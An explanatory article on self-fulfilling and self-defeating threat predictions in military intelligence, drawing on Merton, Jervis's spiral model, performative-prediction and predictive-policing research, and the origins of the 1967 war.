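# Self-fulfilling prediction errors in military intelligence

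## How a wrong threat prediction can come to look right

In military intelligence, a self-fulfilling prediction error is a forecast of hostility that would have proved false if nobody had acted on it, but appears correct because somebody did. It begins with a threat assessment, which is a judgement by people or software of how likely a person, place or state is to be or become hostile. Armies act on many of these judgements before anyone can check them.

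In a hypothetical case, an army's intelligence staff rates a village as hostile because its men travel at night and avoid patrols. The men are smuggling cigarettes, and the villagers want no part in the war. Soldiers raid the village, break down doors and kill two people. A month later, a dozen young men from the village have joined the insurgents, and somebody fires on the next patrol. The staff conclude that their original rating was right, although the raid caused the hostility.

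The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which described it as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that then makes the false belief come true. His main example was an imaginary bank in 1932 that was solvent until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money. In another example, two governments believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to cause the war. Merton called this a "reign of error", because the prophet can point to what happened as proof of being right from the start.

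The staff's rating was wrong even though the predicted event took place. It was a claim about the village as it stood and about what it would do if left alone. The village would have gone on smuggling cigarettes if nobody had raided it. The forecast "this village will turn hostile if we raid it" would have been correct, and it would have been a reason to stay away.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) revises Merton's definition in two ways. Merton required the belief to be false at the outset, which is hard to apply when the target has no settled character. If police attack an unruly crowd and it fights back, for example, it may be unclear whether the crowd was peaceful before. Biggs instead counts the belief as self-fulfilling if the crowd would have dispersed without violence had the police held back. Biggs also requires that at least some of those involved misread the cause, so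 a commander who knows that a raid made enemies is not making this error.

This pattern is hard to prove, because a self-fulfilling explanation can fit the events well and still be wrong. Merton's own example, a bank run, illustrates the problem. Biggs reports that economic historians who studied American banks in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932 on which Merton modelled the parable, found that the banks that failed already differed from those that survived. There is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks.

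### From the data to the next assessment

In the village case the process has six steps: data, assessment, action, response, recorded outcome and next assessment. The data are patrol reports, informers' tips and perhaps drone video, most of it ambiguous. An analyst or a program turns them into an assessment, and a program may flag the village as a threat. Then somebody acts, often on weak evidence. Biggs explains why with the example of police facing a crowd. The police may lose far less by attacking people who would have gone home than by letting a violent mob get out of hand. A commander faces a similar choice, since raiding a harmless village does the army little harm that it can see, while ignoring a dangerous one may get soldiers killed.

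The villagers may respond to the raid by fleeing, submitting, complaining to an official or fighting. Somebody on the army's side then records the outcome, such as weapons found, shots fired, or the number of fighters and civilians killed, and this record becomes data for the next assessment. If the villagers fight, the second hostile rating is better supported than the first because it is based on gunfire rather than on men walking about at night, and it is now true. An honest analyst who arrives after the raid has to rate the village as hostile, but the file contains no evidence of what the villagers would have done without the raid.

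A prediction can pick up its false confirmation along this path in three ways.

In the **reaction route**, the prediction appears correct because the other side responds to actions based on the prediction, as in the example of the raided village. Biggs calls the general form "reactive conflict", in which one side believes the other is aggressive and attacks it, and the other attacks back. The target need not accept the label, or even know about it, because the attack itself changes what the target stands to lose by staying quiet.

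In the **search route**, the acting side looks harder where it expects a threat, and so records more there. Suppose two villages each have twenty rifles hidden under floorboards. Patrols search the village rated hostile every week and the other twice a year. By the end of the year, they have found seventeen rifles in the first village and two in the second. The rifles were there all along, but the record wrongly makes the first village look more heavily armed, and the rating was meant to compare the two.

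In the **recording route**, the side that acts on the prediction also classifies the outcome, using rules that favour the prediction. Suppose an army rates a village as hostile and counts every man of fighting age its soldiers kill there as a fighter. If a raid kills four farmers, the report lists four fighters, which appears to confirm the rating. If the army had rated the village as friendly, it would have recorded the same four deaths as civilian.

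Only the reaction route changes the threat itself. Searching and recording distort only the army's knowledge of the village, so an independent check can correct the error, for example by searching both villages equally often or letting outsiders identify the dead. Such checks don't help after a reaction, because the new fighters really are fighters. Exposing the error then requires evidence of what they intended before the raid. Biggs's definition requires that the target actually become what the believer took it to be, so it covers only the reaction route. The term "self-fulfilling prediction error" covers all three, because in each case the officer who reads the file sees a rating and a record that agrees with it. The routes can also occur together, as when weekly searches turn up more rifles and also make people angry.

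The opposite case is the self-defeating prediction, which would have come true if nobody had acted on it but appears false because somebody did. Merton called it the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes up a standard example from the philosophy of science, in which an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. The growers believe the forecast and switch their land to other uses, so the glut never comes. In the military version, a convoy is warned of an ambush and takes another road. Nobody attacks it, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm. Good warnings can therefore look bad, and anyone whose prediction failed can claim, sometimes correctly, that the precautions worked.

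A prediction can switch between negating itself and fulfilling itself, depending on what people do with it. Houghton (2009) argued in *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations* that the "clash of civilizations" thesis was negating itself at the time but could become self-fulfilling. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) contributed to statisticians' formal theory of predictions that change their own outcomes in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

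### The reaction route between states

For states, the standard account of the reaction route starts from the security dilemma. In the usual definition, given by the political scientist Robert Jervis, many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses the British and German navies as an example. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such fleet could also raid other countries' coasts, stop their trade and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before the First World War, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at Britain. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an instrument against Britain, but he thought the British tended to forget that they could attack German trade and colonies in any quarrel. In real cases, a prediction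 is often partly true from the start and becomes truer as each side responds to it.

In the spiral model, from Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, misperception makes hostility between states escalate. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching memo *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* lays out the steps. One state punishes or threatens another, believing this will improve the other's behaviour. The other is frightened or angry, and becomes more aggressive. The first state concludes that its punishment was too mild and adds more. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation, because even states with compatible goals can have good reason to fear one another.

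The misreading of causes that Biggs included in the definition arises here from how governments see their own conduct. According to the memo, they underestimate how aggressive it is, believe that circumstances forced it on them, and assume that the other side knows this. So when the other side arms, they see unprovoked malice. Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, similarly observes that leaders who build up their country's forces often believe nobody else will feel threatened, because they think their own good intentions are obvious. If an arms race follows, they blame the other state's misperceptions.

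Not every spiral involves a prediction error, though. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera points out that a state may arm knowing that its neighbour will respond with hostility, because it sees no other way to be safe. The state has then predicted its neighbour's behaviour correctly, and Van Evera treats the outcome as a tragedy. By contrast, Van Evera's examples of blunder include the American advance in Korea in 1950 towards the Yalu river, on the Chinese border. The United States failed to realise that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces away from the river.

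The harder objection is that the adversary may have been hostile all along. This is the premise of the deterrence model, the spiral model's rival, in which concessions lead to war because the other side reads them as weakness, asks for more, and stops believing warnings. Advocates of a tough policy often say that it can lead to war only if the opponent wants war anyway. Jervis grants that this is sometimes true, as it was of Hitler, but says leaders have used the argument so often that it deserves suspicion.

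Deciding between the two models requires knowing how the other state would have reacted to different treatment. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, doubts that behaviour alone can settle this, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. If behaviour did reveal the answer, states would presumably notice that they were in a security dilemma and try to deal with it. Jervis instead recommends that historians look in the archives, which sometimes help. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that "short-sighted policies" had driven Turkey and Iran towards the United States and Britain. Jervis thinks this was almost certainly right. But Khrushchev never said whether the Soviet Union would have settled for less influence over its neighbours, so the Soviet motive remains unclear. Historians still disagree about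 1914 even with access to the documents, so an intelligence officer is unlikely to do better during a crisis.

### What automation may add

An automated threat assessment is one whose score, label or text comes from a computer program, no matter who acts on it. The six steps can all happen without a computer, and Merton's war example predates military software. The feedback arises because the people being predicted respond to what the prediction's users do, and a more powerful model would not change that. Brenner (2026), in *Myth of the AI Oracle*, contrasts political forecasting with weather forecasting, because governments react to each other's moves but carrying an umbrella will not stop the rain.

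Automation can speed up this pattern and spread it more widely. Brenner credits AI with extending human ability in speed, scale and complexity, and it extends mistakes in the same way. A staff that rates five villages a week has some time to hear from a second informer or a complaining elder, but a program can rate every household in a province overnight, and the raids may start before any slower evidence arrives. A program with a bad rule also applies it everywhere, while ten analysts tend to make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

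A program's threat score of 0.87 can also seem like a measurement, even when it rests on the same rumours from patrols as a sergeant's hunch. Psychologists have run experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. This bias matters here mainly when people decide whether to act on an assessment, because someone with doubts might otherwise have stopped the process. However, a program can log exactly what it predicted and when, so its errors may be easier to reconstruct than those of a hunch, if someone keeps the log and reads it.

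The most worrying thing the program adds is that its outputs return as training data. After the raid, the village enters the database with the label "hostile". Developers train the next version of the program on that database, and it learns to treat night travel and few conversations with patrols as signs of hostility. It then flags other smuggling villages that no soldier has visited. Human staffs also learn from misleading experience, but someone who was at the raid may remember why the shooting started, while the label doesn't record the cause. In 1962, CIA analysts who lacked photographs wrongly concluded that there were no offensive Soviet missiles in Cuba, because Moscow had never done such a thing before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data is prone to the same error. In the village case, the army's own actions also partly produced that data.

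*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) showed that predictions can become more accurate with no change in the predictor. It used Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a player takes one box or two and the contents depend on what a predictor expected the player to do. The AI's prediction policy stayed fixed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because participants changed their behaviour. The increase came when the AI consistently predicted that people would take both boxes; accuracy hardly changed when it consistently predicted one. Someone who saw only the hit rate might well have concluded that the AI was getting better. The experiment was a game with no enemy, so it does not measure how often armies encounter this effect.

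### Ordinary mistakes that resemble it

The most common error is misidentification. For example, a drone crew mistakes a farmer's shovel for a rifle and kills him. The strike doesn't make the crew's judgment look right, because anyone who reaches the field will find a shovel. The case becomes a self-fulfilling prediction error only if something else happens. For instance, the dead man might count as a fighter under the rules, or his brothers might take up arms and the army might treat that as proof that the family was dangerous.

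Confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes, is closer to a self-fulfilling prediction, but Biggs distinguishes the two because a self-fulfilling prediction requires the target to really change, not just seem to the believer to have changed. This requirement separates confirmation bias from the reaction route. For the search and recording routes, a better test is to give the file to a reader with no stake in the matter. If the analyst was only biased, the neutral reader will see that the evidence is weak. If patrols searched one village twenty-six times as often as the other, or the rules counted dead farmers as fighters, the neutral reader will be fooled too, unless the file also records how often the patrols searched and how the army counted the dead.

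In enemy deception, the enemy plants the false evidence that leads to the prediction. An army parks inflatable tanks in a field, the other side's analysts report an armoured division, and their commanders move troops to meet it. Moving the troops does not make the division real, and the deceivers knew the truth throughout, whereas nobody in the village set out to mislead anyone. But an insurgent group might use deception to start a self-fulfilling prediction, by planting signs of its presence in a neutral village so that the army raids it and drives villagers to join the group. Biggs also considers leaders who deceive their own side by deliberately provoking another state and presenting its response as unprovoked aggression. He still counts this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the plan works only if the public gets the order of events wrong.

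## Why the usual accuracy figures miss the error

Anyone checking a threat-assessment system is likely to start with its precision, the share of flagged cases that the army records as real threats. Precision was perfect in the village case, because the staff flagged one village and it turned hostile. One village proves very little, but the same result across a thousand villages would prove no more about whether the flags were right, even though it would look much better supported.

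### A system with no skill

Suppose an army watches 1,000 sites. Each has a 10% chance of turning hostile within the year if soldiers leave it alone, and a 40% chance if they raid it. The army installs a program that flags 200 sites at random. Soldiers raid all 200 and leave the other 800 alone.

On average, 80 of the 200 flagged sites turn hostile, and so do 80 of the other 800. The program's precision is 40%, while only 10% of the unflagged sites turn hostile, so the program seems to quadruple the army's chance of finding a threat. It flags a fifth of the sites and catches half of the hostile ones. The gap between the two rates is about ten standard errors, too large to attribute to luck. But 160 sites turn hostile in total, compared with the 100 that the army could have expected with no raids.

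The program's error would show up in the no-action rate, the share of flagged sites that would have turned hostile had nobody acted on the flag. Here that rate is 10%, or 20 sites out of 200, the same as everywhere else. But soldiers raided every flagged site, so nobody could observe this rate. The army has records only of flagged sites that were raided and unflagged sites that were not. The hostility rates in those records could be the same whether the program identified sites that were already going to turn hostile or the raids made them hostile.

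| What is really going on | Flagged sites that would turn hostile if left alone (never seen) | Flagged sites hostile after raids (in the file) | Other sites hostile (in the file) | Effect of the raids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill, and raids provoke | 20 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60 more hostile sites |
| Some skill, and raids change nothing | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | None |
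| Great skill, and raids deter | 140 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60 fewer hostile sites |

The army cannot tell these cases apart by any calculation on the file, and collecting more of the same data would not help. With 100,000 sites, it would only have a more exact estimate of the same 40% precision. In the last row, many of the predictions are self-defeating, so the program is better than its precision suggests.

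*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) writes the chance of an outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x is the case and ŷ is the decision. In the example, p*(flagged site, raid) is 40% and p*(flagged site, no raid) is 10%. Precision estimates the first number, but the program's skill depends on the second. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes data like the army's as lacking coverage, because if one model made all the decisions, each kind of case appears with only one decision. Kim and Perdomo's learning method needs data with randomly assigned decisions, and an army that raids every flagged site has none.

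### Stable models

Most machine learning theory assumes that the data stay the same whatever model people use. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption and calls predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are about. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

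In their notation, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on that model. Write Risk(θ, D) for the average error of model θ on data D. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on those same data:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every model θ′

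It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that the other model's use would produce:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every model θ′

The army can check stability by retraining the model on data it already has and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, because it depends on how the world would respond to models that nobody has used. The missing no-action rate is a specific case of this problem.

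A stable model can predict very well and do a lot of harm. Suppose that 200 of the same 1,000 sites lie north of a river and 800 lie south, and that the river makes no difference to anyone's loyalties. The program now gives each site a probability, the army raids any site rated above 25%, and the same odds apply afresh every year. Four models are then stable.

| Forecast | Sites raided | Hostile sites per year |
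|---|---|---|
| 10% everywhere | None | 100 |
| 40% in the north, 10% in the south | The 200 northern sites | 160 |
| 10% in the north, 40% in the south | The 800 southern sites | 340 |
| 40% everywhere | All 1,000 | 400 |

Each of these forecasts comes true every year, and retraining on the year's data produces the same model. A staff using the last one would see a well-tested system in a very dangerous country, even though leaving everyone alone would cut the number of hostile sites by three quarters. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) says that the data at a stable point do not refute the model, and compares stable points to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges what they believe.

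Stability does not even guarantee a low performative risk. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable model is the worst one available. The model has a single setting θ, and using it produces the data value z = εθ. The error is −βθz + (γ/2)θ², where β and γ are constants. Substituting for z gives a performative risk of (γ/2 − εβ)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the risk is −0.25θ², which is highest when θ is zero. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so a developer who kept retraining would get steadily worse results as θ approached zero.

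Looking for the optimal model instead helps only if the error measure counts the right thing. Suppose the measure is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, with 1 for hostile and 0 for peaceful. A correct forecast of 10% then has an average error of 0.09, and a correct forecast of 40% has an average error of 0.24, so the model that leads to no raids is the most accurate of the four. But if a raid made hostility 95% likely, a correct forecast of 95% would have an average error of about 0.05. The most accurate model would then be the one that leads the army to raid every site, because the raids would make nearly everyone hostile, as the model forecast.

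A model can predict well by fitting the world as it is, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or because its use pushes the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict, which they call steering. Both count as success under performative risk. Kim and Perdomo note that one can instead choose a measure that scores only the outcome, not accuracy. If the army's measure were the number of hostile sites, the first row of the table would score best whatever the odds after a raid.

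### Accurate models that harm patients

The closest formal analysis of harm comes from medicine. Van Amsterdam and colleagues studied when a model can make patients worse off and still pass the usual checks. In their main example, a hospital wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. The model is accurate because patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most. They now die even sooner, which makes the model better at separating them from patients with slow-growing tumours.

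Van Amsterdam and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on its predictions, and harmful if some group ends up worse off than before. They proved that a model can be both, and in numerical experiments they found such cases without extreme treatment effects, including some where the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The AUC of the no-skill program in the 1,000-site example also rises, from 0.5 before the raids to about 0.68 after them.

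A rise in AUC can be a sign of harm or of benefit, depending on what people did before. If the army used to raid nobody and now raids the flagged sites, only the flagged sites are treated differently. The gap between the groups can then widen only if the flagged sites get worse, so the rise is a sign of harm. If the army used to raid everyone and now spares the unflagged sites, the same rise means that the spared sites have calmed down. A fall in AUC can also be good news, when treatment has prevented the outcomes that the model predicted, so a hospital that watches only the AUC might drop a model that was saving lives.

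Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a wider definition than that of a self-fulfilling prediction error, since the cancer model was right about who would die sooner before anyone acted on it. They show that when people treat the high-risk group, a self-fulfilling result is guaranteed if the treatment makes the bad outcome more likely for everyone. They consider this unlikely in medicine, because regulators usually approve a treatment only after a randomised trial has found that it helps on average. Nobody runs such trials on raids, so the raid case may be more common in war than its counterpart is in medicine.

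Their rule for reading the AUC also needs a figure from before the model came into use, which requires a record of what happened at the flagged sites when nobody was raiding them. An army that has just arrived has no such record. One that has been there for years has usually raided some sites and not others, but the proofs assume that everyone received the same treatment before the model was used. They also assume a single yes-or-no feature and a population that stays the same. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that even in hospitals, other changes over time can distort a before-and-after comparison, and the problem is surely worse in a war.

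Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is a more promising clue. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated both on the old data and after people start acting on it, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only where treatment has no effect. So if a program correctly put the risk at 10% before the raids, and 40% of the raided sites then turned hostile, something happened that the forecast left out, and the raids are an obvious possible cause. However, this check is impossible if the program only flags sites without giving a probability. And a developer who sees sites turn hostile at four times the predicted rate may well decide that the program underestimated the risk, and retrain it.

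### What retraining does

Retraining is the standard remedy for a model whose predictions no longer match the data. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how it can go wrong with a model used to decide who is offered ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital withholds ECMO from anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant has a predicted chance of 9%, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such deaths, the developers retrain the model on the new records, and it predicts a 0% chance for patients of this kind. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital would not find out because it does not offer ECMO to these patients. The numbers are made up for illustration.

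The same thing happens to the program that singled out the north of the river. Its first forecast of 40% was baseless, but after a year of raids the figure in the data is also 40%. The retrained program is therefore correctly calibrated, and the only visible symptom of the error is gone.

Retraining can also build up the error in small steps, which are harder to notice. Suppose the program only forecasts how many of the 1,000 sites will turn hostile, and the army raids that many, chosen at random. The first forecast is 100, which is correct for a year without raids. The army raids 100 sites, and 40 of them turn hostile, along with 90 of the other 900. The developers therefore raise the next forecast to 130. This time 139 sites turn hostile. As the developers keep updating the forecast, the total rises to about 142 and then settles at about 143. From then on the forecast is right every year,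 and the raids cause about 43 of the 143 sites to turn hostile.

Economists knew about such self-consistent forecasts long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that nobody could reliably forecast an economy, because people would react to any forecast that carried authority. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that at least one forecast will still come true after publication, provided the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. Accurate forecasting is therefore possible, but the forecast that comes true may still be a bad one to publish.

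Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining converges on a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data respond only weakly to changes in the model. The forecast of 143 meets the second condition, because raising the forecast by ten adds only three hostile sites. The 25% threshold for raids violates that condition, because moving one site's rating from 24% to 26% raises its chance of turning hostile from 10% to 40%. As a result, the river example has four stable models.

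Sometimes retraining never settles. In another of their examples, the event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half. A garrison might behave like this if it posted guards only when it expected an attack, and the enemy attacked only when there were no guards. The retrained forecast then swings between 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), lists such oscillation among the known risks of performative models, along with overestimated risk when retraining follows a self-fulfilling loop and underestimated risk when successful prevention has made the cases look safe.

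### Patrols that find what they look for

In all these examples, the raids changed the sites. Searching flagged sites more thoroughly than others can produce the same figures without any change to the sites. Suppose 40% of the 1,000 sites hide weapons, whatever the army does. Soldiers search the 200 flagged sites thoroughly and find all 80 caches. The other 800 sites have 320 caches, but the army hears of only one in four, or 80. Its records again show caches at 80 of the 200 flagged sites and 80 of the 800 others, so the flagged sites again look four times as likely to hide weapons.

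Research on predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, shows most clearly how this builds up over time. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models it with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, red and black, and each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer sees a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour. Nobody records crimes in the district without a patrol.

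Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, perhaps because of an old campaign against street drinking. The officer goes to the red district on 60% of days and, on average, finds 60% of the new crimes there. Nothing corrects the red district's lead, because more visits there produce more recorded crimes. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share of red is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting numbers, not on the true crime rates. If the urn starts with 60 and 40, the share will usually end up between about 50% and 70%. If it starts with only 6 and 4, the share can easily end up anywhere between 30% and 86%. If the officer instead chose a district by tossing a fair coin each morning, the new records would approach an even split.

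If every patrol goes to the district with the longer record, the officer starts in the red district and never leaves. After 100 more recorded crimes, red has 160 of the 200 balls, or 80%. After 900 more, it has 96%. The black district stays at 40, and crime there could triple without anyone recording it. Some real systems work more like this. PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and elsewhere used, identified the areas with the highest predicted crime each day, and officers went there.

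Patrolling in proportion to the record isn't safe either once the true rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of seeing a crime in one district and 11% in the other, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the second. But if the urn starts with 50 balls of each colour and follows its average path, the second district needs more than a trillion recorded crimes before it holds nine tenths of the record. A system that discards old records gets there much faster, because each new crime then counts for more.

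Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, building on earlier work by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. They compared the two areas with the most recorded drug crime (609 and 379 incidents). Estimates of actual drug use suggested that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. In the simulated urn model, which gave old records less weight over time, it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. Because the patrols were simulated and drug use was estimated from public health data, the results show how such a system can behave, not what Oakland's police did.

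Outside reports protect an army from this error less than they protect a police force. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents report crime at its true rate wherever the patrols go, and they suspect that this assumption makes their results look better than they should. Villagers who fear the soldiers or the insurgents may report nothing. Measuring performative risk does not help, because an army can calculate it only from recorded outcomes, which the patrols have distorted. An army that labels outcomes by biased rules has the same problem, even if it searches everywhere equally.

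### Where the theory stops short of war

The mathematics is well developed, but there is little evidence from real systems. Kehrenberg and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that they know of no work that has recorded a real distribution map, D(θ), by putting one model after another into use and collecting the data that followed. Doing so would be slow and expensive, and in some fields unethical. Most experiments take an existing dataset, often of credit applicants, and add an invented rule for how people respond. Researchers can therefore use the theory to work out which errors are possible and under what conditions, but not how often they happen.

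Several of its standard assumptions also fit a war badly. The basic theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. But a village that soldiers raided last spring will not respond to a second raid as it did to the first. The theory also assumes that the world settles down after each change of model, and that the developers wait until it has. Extensions exist for responses that depend on the past or arrive gradually, but the main ones still assume that a model left in place for long enough leads to a steady state, and a war may end or change character before that happens.

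An opponent may also adapt on purpose. Perdomo and colleagues discuss people who try to beat a model under the name of strategic classification. A loan applicant changes whatever the bank looks at, such as the number of open credit lines, as long as doing so is worthwhile, but is no more likely to repay than before. In the village, the smugglers would stop travelling at night. Insurgents could do the same, and the program would then miss them.

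The guarantees about retraining, however, depend on the data shifting smoothly as the model changes. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of related work, identifies this assumption as the main difference between performative prediction and neighbouring approaches, which model what people want instead. A loan applicant doesn't care whether the bank's model is any good, but an enemy wants the army to make mistakes and will look for places where a small change in behaviour causes a large change in the assessment. Planting signs of insurgents in a neutral village works this way, and the program would record the resulting hostility as a successful prediction.

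The opponent may also have a forecasting program. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe work on several institutions whose models affect the same population, such as banks competing for the same customers. Under some conditions the models settle into an equilibrium, and under others they keep shifting chaotically. Two armies that each retrain their models on the other's reactions would be in a similar position, except that each army would also be the population the other was trying to predict.

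## The false warning of 1967 and the alarm of spring 1973

Threat predictions changed their own outcomes long before armies used software to make them. In May 1967 Egypt acted on a false report that Israel was about to invade Syria, and within a month Israel was at war with both countries. In the spring of 1973 Israel prepared for an Egyptian attack that never came. When Egypt and Syria did attack that October, Israeli intelligence had explained away the signs until that morning. The 1967 warning looks like a self-fulfilling prediction error and the spring 1973 alarm like a self-defeating prediction, but historians dispute both readings.

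### From the report to the war

On 13 May 1967 the Soviet Union wrongly told Egypt that Israel was massing about 11 brigades to attack Syria. According to Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War*, which draws on Egyptian records and interviews, the warning reached Cairo through at least three channels. Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, heard it during a stopover in Moscow, and Egyptian intelligence and the foreign ministry each heard it in Egypt. Vladimir Semenov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, told Egyptian diplomats to expect an attack by land and air between 17 and 21 May, according to the Middle East Journal's *May 1967* (2017).

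Egypt had a defence pact with Syria. On 14 May the Egyptian military commander, Field Marshal Abd al-Hakim Amer, ordered troops into Sinai, the desert between the Suez Canal and Israel. His order, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Egypt's Statement on Troop Movements into Sinai* (1967), cited "reliable reports" of "huge Israeli troop concentrations" on the Syrian border and added that the Israelis' own declarations supported them. The same day the Egyptian chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, went to Syria to check. He found no Israeli forces near the border, according to Fandom's *Six Day War*, a wiki article that gives the usual account, but Egypt still mobilised.

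On 16 May Fawzi asked the United Nations to withdraw its peacekeepers from their observation posts along the border. He wrote that Egyptian troops were in Sinai to act if Israel attacked any Arab country, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Egypt expelled the peacekeepers on 19 May. In a report that appears in the United Nations' *UN Emergency Force (UNEF)* (1967), Secretary-General U Thant told the Security Council that the situation was "extremely menacing". On 23 May Egypt barred Israeli ships from the Straits of Tiran, the sea route to Israel's southern port of Eilat.

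Israel called up its reserves. The CIA's *The Six-Day War*, an estimate from late May, said that the Israelis would "feel compelled to go to war" unless the major powers reopened the strait. By 3 June, according to the CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), more and more Israelis believed their country must either strike very soon or get absolutely firm guarantees from the West. On 5 June Israel attacked Egypt. The war spread to Jordan and Syria and ended on 10 June.

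### Why disproving the report did not stop the crisis

Egypt might have stood down after Fawzi's finding if the brigades had been its only reason to move. But Israeli ministers and officers had publicly threatened to bring down the Syrian government after a series of border clashes, and Elbahtimy describes how anxiously Cairo followed these threats. Fawzi could establish that no invasion force was at the border on 14 May, but Israel relied heavily on reservists, whom it could call up within days, so he could not rule out an invasion force by the 20th. Amer's order also bears the same date as Fawzi's trip, so Egypt can hardly have waited for a thorough check.

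Turning back would also have been embarrassing. Many of the troops had passed through Cairo on their way east, in full view of the public. According to an American estimate from the time, since published by the US State Department, Nasser had probably moved because of the Israeli threats and because some action would improve his standing in the Arab world. Withdrawing because the threat had turned out to be imaginary would have damaged that standing.

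Within about a week, it hardly mattered whether the report was true. The Israeli government knew where its own brigades were. It was reacting to the Egyptian army in Sinai, the departure of the peacekeepers and the closure of the strait, all of which were real. Egypt now faced a real Israeli mobilisation. This followed the spiral model, except that a third country had supplied the first false belief.

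### Would the war have come anyway?

Karsh (2017), in *An Inevitable Conflict*, accepts that the false warning set off the events that led to war, but argues that another all-out Arab-Israeli war was already "a foregone conclusion". If that war would otherwise have come in 1970 or 1975, the warning could still have caused the war of 1967. The objection succeeds only if something like the June war would have broken out that summer without the warning.

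Forecasts from just before the crisis suggest that war was not obviously close. In April 1967 the CIA thought the chances were good that the threat of great-power intervention would keep both sides from trying to settle their dispute by force. Aharon Yariv, the head of Israeli military intelligence, expected Egypt to avoid another war while so much of its army was fighting in Yemen, although he granted that things could deteriorate before 1970. Neither forecast proves what would have happened, since intelligence services often fail to see wars coming.

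Similar alarms had passed without a war. In February 1960, during another period of tension on the Syrian border, Egypt moved its army into Sinai and caught Israel off guard, but the crisis ended peacefully. JTA's *U.N. Teams Disprove Charges of Israel Massing Troops Against Syria* reported that seven teams of UN observers, apparently in the autumn of 1966, spent a day inspecting the Israeli side of the Syrian border and found no sign of mobilisation. So neither a false report nor an Egyptian deployment was enough to cause a war. In 1967 Egypt also removed the peacekeepers and closed the strait, and the Soviet report gave it no obvious reason for the closure.

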